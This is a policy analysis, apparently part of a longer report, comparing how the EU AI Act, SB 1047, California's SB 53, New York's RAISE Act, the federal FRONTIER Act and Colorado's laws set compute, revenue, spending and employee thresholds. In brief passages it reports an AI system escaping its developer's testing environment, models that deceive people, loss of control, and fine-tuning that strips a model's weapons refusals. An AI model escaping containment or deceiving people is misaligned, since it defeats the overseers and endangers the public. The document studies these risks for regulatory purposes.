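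Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The first two requirements don't apply to models released under a free and open-source licence, unless they are systemic-risk models.

The presumption of systemic risk starts at 10^25 FLOP. A provider counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters toward the 10^23 threshold, but nearly all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities toward the 10^25 threshold, with the exceptions listed in the previous section.

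A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold or learning that it will. Providers usually learn this before they cross it, because large training runs require planning. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run starts, and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. The notification must state the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at that figure.

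Providers whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking their compute. Suppose a company plans a pre-training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, releases the model, and later adds reinforcement learning that takes another 2 × 10^24. The Commission treats everything the same provider does to a model after pre-training begins as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The two-week notification period starts when the company knows that the extra training will take the model over the threshold. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model anyway and fine the company.

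### Rebutting the presumption

A provider can argue, when it submits its notification, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, most obviously about the model's capabilities. The act reserves the systemic-risk classification for models whose capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", so a provider can submit test results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, to show that its model falls short. The Commission also recommends describing the model's design, its training data and the tools it will use.

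In the Commission's view, a model as capable as the best is a systemic-risk model even if it refuses dangerous requests, because the risks still exist and someone has to keep managing them. The company can count its safeguards towards its legal duties, but it can't use them to contest the classification.

The provider's duties apply from when the model meets the condition, including while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties continue. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider is told of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can also still use its separate power to designate the model later.

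The Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the presumption becomes easier to rebut as the field advances. GPT-4, the first model above 10^25 FLOP, was among the best in the world in 2023. Epoch AI now lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the EU threshold. A company that has just crossed 10^25 therefore has a better case than it would have had three years ago. The Commission will also consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. But each rebuttal applies to only one model, and only after the provider has prepared a file and the Commission has read it, so rebuttals can't substitute for a higher threshold.

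The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the European Commission has said it will base enforcement on the guidelines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Providers received the first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

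### Changing someone else's model

Many companies *fine-tune* an existing model, which means training it further on additional data, instead of training one from scratch. SB 1047, the EU guidelines and the New York law set different rules for when such a company takes on a developer's duties.

SB 1047 set fixed thresholds for when fine-tuning created a new covered model. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the new model's developer. Fine-tuning below these thresholds could produce a *covered model derivative*. Unmodified copies and copies combined with other software were also derivatives. The original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose unreasonable risks.

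SB 1047's clause on fine-tuned derivatives covered copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out a copy fine-tuned for $50,000, and so would have missed cheap attempts to remove a model's safeguards. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, described 3 × 10^25 operations as the minimum for a derivative, but the final text makes it the maximum. Because the bill was vetoed, nobody had to resolve these problems with the clause.

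Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the threshold for modifying it is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. For the largest of the Commission's eight examples, which took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, the threshold is about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission chose a proportion because training on the same new data takes more compute in a larger model. A fixed number would have caught minor changes to large models and missed major changes to small ones.

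Developers often keep their compute totals secret. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold:

- For a systemic-risk model, a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The fallback can be much stricter than the ordinary rule. If the original training took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a modifier who knows this can use up to 10^26 FLOP before becoming a provider. The fallback limit for a modifier who doesn't know is a thirtieth of that. The difference is greater just below the systemic-risk threshold. For an original model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the ordinary limit is 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the fallback is about ninety times lower. Customers therefore face a lower limit when the original developer keeps its training compute secret, even though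 they may have had no say in that decision.

A modifier who becomes a provider generally has to document only the changes and the new data. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified version is also presumed to be one, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee what such a large modification will do. It acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were that large. Reinforcement learning could change this, since a company might take an openly downloadable model and spend heavily on teaching it to reason.

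New York's law has no separate compute threshold for modifications. Under the New York State Senate's text, a model's total compute includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that a developer applies to an earlier model. That total determines whether the *model* is a frontier model. A company is a frontier *developer*, however, only if it has trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the definition. The natural reading is that only the compute a company uses itself counts toward its status. California's SB 53 has the same wording.

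Suppose one company trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations and another company modifies it. The table shows whether the second company would have a developer's duties, based on the natural reading of the New York text and, for SB 1047, Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices.

| Operations used by the modifier | SB 1047 (vetoed) | EU, original compute known | EU, original compute unknown | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
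| 10^24 | No | No | No | No |
| 4 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

New York is the most lenient towards firms that modify models, and none of these rules covers the company in the top row. That is sensible if the firm is teaching a model its own product catalogue, but more worrying if it has trained away the model's refusal to help with weapons. The amount of compute used is little help in telling these two cases apart.

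The New York wording has a stranger result when the original model is below the compute threshold. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a second company adds 4 × 10^25, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the finished product is a frontier model. But neither company reached the threshold with its own training, so on the natural reading this frontier model has no frontier developer, and nobody owes the duties. The statute doesn't settle the point, and a court could avoid this result by crediting the second company with the whole total, because the definition of a frontier model includes the original run.

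The EU guidelines come closer to an answer. In a scaled-down version of the example, the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the modification took 3 × 10^24. The second company is a provider because its modification used more than a third of the original model's compute. The annex to the guidelines also requires providers that build on existing parameters to count the compute that produced them. That appears to bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and trigger the presumption of systemic risk, although the guidelines do not discuss this case.

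### How many models are above the lines

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of named models has 33 estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more. Another 22 are probably below that threshold, but Epoch AI could not confidently rule them out. Only two were estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). Grok 4 has since joined them. The list predates the current frontier models, so the true numbers are higher now.

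Epoch AI marks its estimates for only nine of the 33 models as high-precision, and its figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Where developers published too little, Epoch often worked backward from test scores. This method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Six of the 33 models have estimates no more than 30% above 10^25, which is within the error that the Commission allows providers in their own calculations. For some models, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the EU presumption applies.

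Claude Opus 4 also shows how SB 1047's cost condition might have mattered. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 1.5 × 10^26 operations cost about $105 million. If prices kept falling at the rate they reported, the same computing would have cost about $75 million a year later. If these estimates are right and training began in late 2024 or afterwards, the bill would not have covered the model, even though it was well above the compute threshold.

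Twelve developers built the 33 models on the list, and 19 of those models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A regulator's workload depends on the number of companies as well as the number of models, because some duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply once per company, and others apply to every model.

Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would have passed each threshold by the end of each year in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected the total compute available for AI, set aside a share for training released models, and divided that share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

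| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The number of models crossing each threshold grows every year. The forecasts don't translate directly into the number of models the law covers. Some of the models counted will be available only in China, and it is unclear whether video generators count as general-purpose under the EU AI Act. The totals also exclude other companies' versions of a model, and they miss obscure models because the underlying database favours well-known ones.

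Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method but projected a similar number of models above 10^26, about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 compared with Kumar and Manning's 24. The estimate ranged from about 10 if investment stalled to about 80 if it boomed. Epoch AI expected more than 200 by the start of 2030. The number of models above the EU's lower threshold, 10^23, has already grown quickly. According to Epoch AI, only two models were above it in 2020, developers released more than 40 in 2023 alone, and there were at least 324 by May 2025.

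Both forecasts assumed that training runs would keep growing, and the evidence since then is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run of more than 2 × 10^27 should have followed Grok 4 within a year, but Grok 4's is still the largest known run. Transformer reported in 2025 that companies were using much of their compute for experiments to find better training methods before committing to very large runs. Despite its size, Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller rivals. Developers may also have trained larger models without disclosing the totals, which is plausible given Anthropic's spending. The forecasts for 10^26 are therefore hard to check from outside, even for the year now ending.

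Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no growth. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number, but a model could drop out of coverage because a competitor had trained a larger one, even though it was no less dangerous than before.

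## Revenue and research spending as triggers

California, New York and Illinois use training compute to decide which developers their AI laws cover, and revenue to decide how much those developers have to do. A frontier developer has only a few duties unless its revenue also exceeds $500 million, which makes it a large frontier developer.

### The two tiers in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Under both laws, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Under the New York State Senate's text, a smaller developer's report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, its supported languages and output types, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Many developers already publish a *model card*, a document describing a new model, and a card that includes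 these items satisfies the law.

Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow, however. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Smaller developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models.

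A large frontier developer must do all this and also publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if one does, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The company's transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them. Every three months, the company must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. New York also requires the company to provide a disclosure statement naming its main owners and to pay a fee to cover the cost of running the scheme.

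The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators, calls the bill "very light-touch" because it sets no standard that a framework has to meet. Even so, a developer's duties depend heavily on its revenue. A developer with $600 million in revenue must publish how it checks whether its models could help someone build a weapon. A developer with $400 million that has trained an equally capable model must list the languages the model supports, but neither law requires it to test the model.

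Morrison Foerster notes that New York's law exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, while California's does not.

### Penalties that apply only to large developers

The New York text sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers that breach their duties. Section 1427 lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalty applies when "a large frontier developer" fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish documents and report incidents, but the section doesn't mention them. Section 1428 allows a further fine of $1,000 for each day a company goes without a required disclosure statement, but only large frontier developers have to file one.

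SB 53, formally California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), has the same gap. Its penalty section lists the same four failures and again names only large frontier developers, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Illinois's general penalty clause follows the same pattern.

A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue could therefore conceal a deadly incident, breaking the law in both states, without facing a fine under either act. The attorneys general might try to use broader statutes against unlawful business practices, and the RAISE Act provides that its duties add to those in other laws. It is unclear whether legislators intended this gap. They might have wanted the lower tier to be little more than a request for information, but incident reporting would then be an odd duty to include.

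### How the $500 million test arose

According to the Assembly committee's analysis, California legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million "to address opposition concerns". In the same round of changes, they dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited the safety framework to large developers. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless it was amended further. The analysis does not estimate what compliance would cost a company with $100 million or $500 million in revenue.

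New York started from a different test. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025, S. 6953-B, didn't mention revenue. It covered two kinds of model:

- A model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million.
- A model made by distilling one of those models, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

The act imposed duties only on "large developers", meaning those that had trained at least one such model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models.

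The distillation test addressed a weakness of compute thresholds, since a student model can gain much of its teacher's ability with a small fraction of the compute. But it would have applied to few start-ups. A company that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model would have produced a covered model, but its total spending would have been too low to make it a large developer. The test would mainly have covered the smaller models that leading companies distil from their own best ones.

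The 2026 amendment replaced all of this with California's definitions. Morrison Foerster describes the result as closer alignment between the two states, which may make compliance easier for developers that operate in both. Companies that spend heavily on training but sell little gained the most. Under the first version, such a company had the full set of duties once it spent $100 million on compute, but it now has the lighter duties and no penalties until its revenue passes $500 million.

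Companies that distil models also benefited, because a distilled model now counts only if its own training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. For the largest developers, the maximum fine for repeat violations fell from $30 million to $3 million, and they could prepare one framework for both states.

As Morrison Foerster says, the amendment narrowed the group of developers with the heavier duties, since it excluded companies with low revenue. But it also widened the law's coverage by removing the $100 million cost condition. A company that trains one model just above 10^26 operations, at the estimated late-2026 cost of about $31 million, would have had no duties under the first version. It is now a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer if it has enough revenue from any source.

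### The case for regulating the company

Coverage under all three state laws depends first on the model and second on the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base coverage under a frontier AI law on the company's characteristics. Their argument has four main premises.

*Many of the risks come from the company as a whole rather than from any one model.* A foreign government might steal a poorly guarded training method and use it to build powerful models of its own, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if a capable autonomous agent lacks the information needed to make biological weapons but a much weaker model at the same company can provide it. Rules that apply to each model separately would miss these risks.

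*The other available triggers work badly.* Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a law that applies only once a model shows dangerous capabilities. Researchers disagree about how to measure such capabilities, and the law would reward developers for not testing their models, since an untested model would never trigger it. They also consider rules based on how people use AI. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, which would have required businesses to assess the AI systems they used in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. As the bill was worded, an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Users also can't do much about a tendency to deceive people that a model developed during training.

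*Companies change more slowly than models.* Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten firms at the frontier in the United States. A legislator without a technical background can follow those firms' spending more easily than how they train their models. The paper compares AI developers with banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators can instead approve one product at a time, because a drugmaker's later actions rarely make a drug that has already shipped more dangerous.

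*A high spending threshold leaves small companies alone.* It also lets regulators, who have few technical staff, concentrate on a handful of firms.

In the paper's sample definition, a "covered frontier developer" is any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means developing or training advanced models on large and varied data sets to produce something that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical human, or better. Ball and Ramakrishnan say legislators could choose a different amount or count only spending on compute.

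Regulating the company would also remove the need to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a report for a "substantially modified" model, and developers will have to work out what that means. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that the company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found in its models, and file an extra report before an especially risky decision.

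The premise about company-wide risks is convincing, but it supports company-wide duties more than it supports an entity-based trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a law could cover any developer with one model above 10^26 operations and then regulate the whole company, which they call "a sensible, intermediate step". SB 53 and the RAISE Act already do part of this by requiring safety frameworks to address internal governance and the security of model weights. The case for removing compute from the trigger therefore depends more on how badly compute predicts capability and whether spending would predict it better.

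Research spending is also hard to define. A company may use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, and the same engineers may work on a chatbot and on advertising software. Someone has to decide what share of those costs counts as covered research. The sample definition also depends on a company's aims and on a comparison with human cognition, both of which a company could dispute. A regulator would find it even harder to check how much a company *plans* to spend. These questions may be easier to settle than the ones about compute, since accountants routinely allocate shared costs, but much would still be open to dispute.

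Spending at the frontier is also less stable than the argument suggests. By Epoch AI's figures, $1 billion would have paid for more than two years of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure at its 2023 rate of spending, but only about nine days at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. A fixed spending threshold will therefore become less useful for identifying the most advanced developers, as a fixed compute threshold does. The consequences are milder, though, because cheaper computing brings smaller and smaller companies above a compute threshold, while any company above a spending threshold still has $1 billion to spend, apart from the effects of inflation.

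Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss two objections. They think courts can deal with the first, that companies could split themselves up to stay below the threshold. They admit they have no very good answer to the second, that dangerous capabilities might spread to firms well behind the frontier.

### The federal bill's two spending tiers

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, combines compute, revenue and spending. A company has to have trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations before the bill applies to it. It then enters a higher tier if it meets both of that tier's conditions, counting its affiliates and the previous 36 months together:

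- A *large frontier developer* has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending.
- A *very large frontier developer* has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending.

The US House of Representatives' text counts money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how the company's accounts treat the spending. It covers all AI development, not just work on frontier models, but doesn't list running a finished model for customers. Companies repeat the calculation on the first day of every month.

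The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say they want to regulate a few companies and leave start-ups alone (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Scott Franklin says that tying coverage to large research investments avoids "one-size-fits-all mandates".

Developers in each tier have all the duties of the tier below, plus others. The table compares these duties with those in the two state laws. In the federal column, "large" includes very large developers.

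| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report published with each new model | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | All, within 15 days | All, within 72 hours | All, within 72 hours |
| Published safety framework | Large | Large | Large |
| Regular summaries of risk from internal use | Large | Large | Large |
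| Disclosure statement and fee | None | Large | Large |
| Annual independent audit | None | None | Large |
| Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body | None | None | Very large |
| Who can be fined for missing reports | Large only | Large only | All frontier developers |

An auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass the audit. A licensed assessor checks whether a very large developer's framework, governance and safeguards are good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessor must report to the government at least every six months, and its review includes models that the company uses only internally.

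The bill's lowest tier is stricter than the states' because it treats any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt. Representative Erin Houchin, in her statement supporting the bill, mentioned an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. If such an escape counts as a loss of control, the developer would have to report it under the bill, while the state laws' clause on loss of control would require a report only if someone were killed or injured.

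The second difference is that fines of up to $1 million per violation apply to every frontier developer, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. Smaller developers' reports must include risk assessments carried out under "the frontier AI framework at issue", a duty that is hard to interpret because only large developers need a framework. A company without one may have nothing to put in that part of the report.

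The bill's strongest power applies to any frontier developer, regardless of revenue or spending. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a developer's work on a model, or its use of one, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating such an order could cost the developer up to $10 million a day.

The bill is not law. In September 2026, LegiScan still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, one of the two committees the House referred it to in July. Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the AI bills that had left committee had reached the House floor.

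### A laboratory with almost no sales

Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in 2024 and a reported $2 billion more in early 2025. It had no product, and Sutskever had said it would not release one until it had built a safe superintelligence. It has not disclosed how much compute it uses, so suppose that it, or a company like it, trains a model above 10^26 operations.

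In California and New York, the company would be in the lower tier, where it would not need a safety framework or face fines. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition, it would be fully covered in any year in which it spent more than $1 billion on research. The federal bill's large tier requires both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, so a laboratory with no revenue could spend $20 billion and remain in the lowest tier.

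Whether a company is covered might depend on what counts as revenue. Neither the federal bill nor the New York text defines "gross revenues", and California's definitions, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, don't either. A company with $3 billion in the bank at 4% interest earns $120 million a year. If interest counts, the company passes the federal revenue condition in about five months without selling anything. To pass the states' $500 million threshold the same way, it would need $12.5 billion.

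The federal revenue condition is hard to justify by ability to pay, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an audit. A better argument is that a company with no customers has probably not released its model, so strangers can't misuse it. But someone could still steal the model, or the company could lose control of it. The bill requires large developers to report on internal use, so its sponsors evidently take those risks seriously.

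### A conglomerate with revenue from elsewhere

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about $350 billion in revenue in 2024, roughly three-quarters of it from advertising. At that rate it takes in $500 million in about half a day, so the revenue test does not measure the size of its AI business. The test still classifies Alphabet correctly, because the company also spends many billions of dollars a year on AI and would be in the top tier on any of these measures.

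Revenue and research spending give different results for a company with high sales and modest AI work. A manufacturer with $50 billion in sales that trains a single frontier model for $31 million would be a large frontier developer in California and New York, with the same duties as Google. The federal bill would keep it in the lowest tier, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition would exclude it completely. Using revenue is reasonable if the higher tier is meant to spare companies that can't afford compliance, since the manufacturer can easily pay for a safety framework, but spending is the better measure if the purpose is to find the developers doing the riskiest work.

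Even the federal measure can misclassify a company, because it counts spending on narrow AI. A carmaker that spent $1 billion over three years on driver-assistance software and then trained one frontier model would qualify as a large frontier developer, although almost none of the money went into general-purpose AI.

The affiliate rule matters most for AI companies with little revenue of their own. Under the state laws, a small AI subsidiary must add its parent's revenue to its own, which makes sense because the parent can pay the subsidiary's bills. Investors that don't control a company are not affiliates. Amazon and Google have each put billions of dollars into Anthropic as minority investors, but their revenue doesn't count as Anthropic's. A laboratory with very rich backers can therefore remain in the lower tier.

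The federal bill defines affiliates less clearly than the New York text, which includes control "directly or indirectly". The bill mentions only companies linked through an intermediary, so a literal reading could leave out a parent that owns its AI subsidiary directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, and a court might well read the clause more broadly, but it would be easy to correct before a vote.

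### A developer that outgrows last year's revenue

The state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company can stay in the lower tier for up to twelve months after its business has become very large. Anthropic shows how much this can matter. According to the company, its revenue was running at about $1 billion a year at the start of 2025 and more than $5 billion a year by that August. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described growth from about $100 million to $1 billion over the course of 2024. If revenue grew at a steady rate during that year, the total for 2024 was:

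($1,000 million − $100 million) ÷ ln(10) ≈ $390 million

If SB 53 had been in force in 2025, Anthropic would probably have been below its $500 million revenue threshold for the whole year. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, which was probably a frontier model by Epoch AI's estimate. A leading developer could therefore have released a frontier model without having to publish a safety framework or face a fine, although Anthropic was already publishing a framework voluntarily.

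The federal bill's large tier would have worked better. Its revenue condition is low, so coverage depends mostly on spending, and companies spend money on a model before they earn any from it. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 alone, so its development spending had very likely passed $1 billion well before it released Claude Opus 4, even excluding the cost of serving customers. It would then have had 90 days from the monthly check to publish a framework, assuming the law had been in force for at least a year.

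The very large tier would have applied later, however, because its revenue condition is much higher. On the same assumption of steady growth, Anthropic's revenue over the 36 months to August 2025 came to about $2 billion, well short of the required $5 billion, even though it was by then earning at a rate of more than $5 billion a year. A three-year total heavily weights the period when a young company was small.

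The long window can keep a company in the federal bill's large tier after its spending falls. A developer that spends $1.2 billion in one year and then stops can remain in that tier for up to three years. Under the state laws, a single year with revenue of $500 million or less moves a company back to the lower tier the following January, even if its customers still use the same models.

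## Employee numbers and small-business exemptions in fairness law

Laws on unfair decisions affect far more businesses than laws on frontier models do, because any landlord, clinic or staffing agency can buy software that ranks people. Many of these businesses are small, so legislators have had to decide whether to exempt them from some duties. They have usually measured size by number of employees.

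### Colorado's 2024 exemption

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) based a deployer's duties on how the deployer used an AI system. A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a *substantial factor* in one, meaning that its output helped make the decision and could change the outcome. Anyone doing business in Colorado who used such a system was a deployer, regardless of how many employees they had.

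The number of employees affected only how much a deployer had to do. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees (two half-time workers count as one) could be exempt from some of the duties.

| Deployer's duty under SB 24-205 | 50 or more employees | Under 50, conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| Use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Yes |
| Run a risk management policy and programme | Yes | No |
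| Assess each system's impact every year and after major changes | Yes | No |
| Review each system every year for discrimination | Yes | No |
| Describe its high-risk systems on its website | Yes | No |
| Tell people about the system before the decision | Yes | Yes |
| After an adverse decision, give reasons, a chance to correct data and an appeal | Yes | Yes |
| Report any discrimination it discovers to the attorney general within 90 days | Yes | Yes |

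A small deployer also had to meet four conditions for as long as it used the system:

- It did not train the system on its own data.
- It used the system only for purposes that the developer had disclosed.
- If the system kept learning, it learned from other sources of data.
- It gave the people affected access to any comparable impact assessment that the developer had supplied.

These conditions make sense if a small firm that uses a product as supplied adds little risk of its own. A firm that retrains the product on its past hiring decisions might introduce a bias the developer never had a chance to find.

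The exemption removed fixed costs, such as that of writing a risk management policy, which is roughly the same for a hundred applicants as for a hundred thousand. Small deployers still had to provide notices and appeals, which cost more as the number of applicants grows.

The act didn't require small deployers to assess the software, and it didn't clearly require developers to do so either. Developers had to explain how they had evaluated a system for discrimination and give deployers what they would need for an impact assessment, but they could leave the assessment itself to the deployer. Because of this weakness in the drafting, a system might never have had an impact assessment if every customer had fewer than 50 employees.

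The exemption also had no affiliate rule, so on a literal reading a 20-person subsidiary of a very large company could have claimed it. With no grace period, a deployer would have lost the exemption as soon as it hired its fiftieth employee. The act slightly eased the effect of losing it by requiring a risk management programme to be reasonable for the deployer's "size and complexity", so a 60-person firm could have run a simpler programme than a bank.

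Small developers got no exemption at all. A five-person start-up that sold hiring software owed the same documentation as a large supplier.

The act was "never implemented" (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), so nobody knows how well any of this would have worked.

### The failed proposal to exempt firms under 250 employees

While the act was still due to start in February 2026, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning artificial intelligence systems* proposed a much broader exemption. The bill, which failed, would have excused a business from the entire act if it had fewer than 250 employees *or* less than $5 million in revenue the year before. It would also have exempted local governments with fewer than 100,000 residents, reduced the list of consequential decisions to employment and public safety, and delayed the act until August 2027.

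Because a business had to pass only one of the two tests to be exempt, the revenue test would have added almost no exemptions. It would have made a difference only for a business with at least 250 employees and under $5 million in revenue, which is less than $20,000 per employee. The employee test would have exempted an investment firm with 100 staff and $1 billion in revenue.

The exemption also applied to developers. A 200-person software company could have sold a hiring tool to the largest employers in the state without giving them any documentation. Those employers would still have had to assess the tool, but the act would no longer have guaranteed them the information they needed to do so.

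### Whether SB 26-189 has an exemption

Commentary on the replacement law, signed in May 2026, leaves some doubt about whether it exempts small businesses. Alston & Bird (2026) write that it has no "carve-out" for small deployers, but Tech Jack Solutions reports only that the exemption's scope has changed and tells readers to check the threshold in the enrolled bill.

Colorado's act has no size threshold for developers or deployers. The General Assembly's enrolled text defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado that deploys a covered ADMT" (automated decision-making technology). The act defines "employer" and "employee" by cross-reference to another Colorado statute, but neither term limits who counts as a deployer. Its exemptions depend on the sector or the technology. For example, insurers that already follow the state's insurance rules on algorithms count as compliant in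 their insurance business, but not when they hire staff.

SB 24-205 excused small deployers from risk management programmes, impact assessments, annual reviews and website statements. SB 26-189 drops those duties for deployers of every size, so the loss of the exemption matters less than it might seem. Tech Jack Solutions suggests that small businesses that were exempt before are probably "inside" the new law, but most of them were inside the old one too, because they still had to exercise reasonable care, send notices and hear appeals.

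Small deployers no longer have an explicit duty of care or a duty to report discrimination they discover. They must now keep compliance records for three years, whereas the old act's record-keeping rule was part of the impact assessment duty, from which they were exempt. The new act may also cover more software, because an output need only be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in a decision. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that this is probably a lower bar than the old "substantial factor" test.

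A few provisions might still make compliance easier for a small firm. A deployer can give the pre-decision notice by posting it prominently where people apply. It has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act doesn't define. A firm with two people in its office could argue that it can't reasonably offer as much review as a bank, but the attorney general might disagree.

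Because the law has no size limit, the attorney general is responsible for every deployer in the state. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, so the attorney general will have to be selective. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, reports that the attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust, but objects that the statement isn't binding. Small firms that make honest mistakes may be safe in practice, but they lack the certainty that a statutory threshold would give them.

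Enforcement may not start in January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the court order in xAI's lawsuit also covers any replacement law passed in the 2026 session. The order bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was still suspended.

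### Lighter procedures and lower fines in the EU

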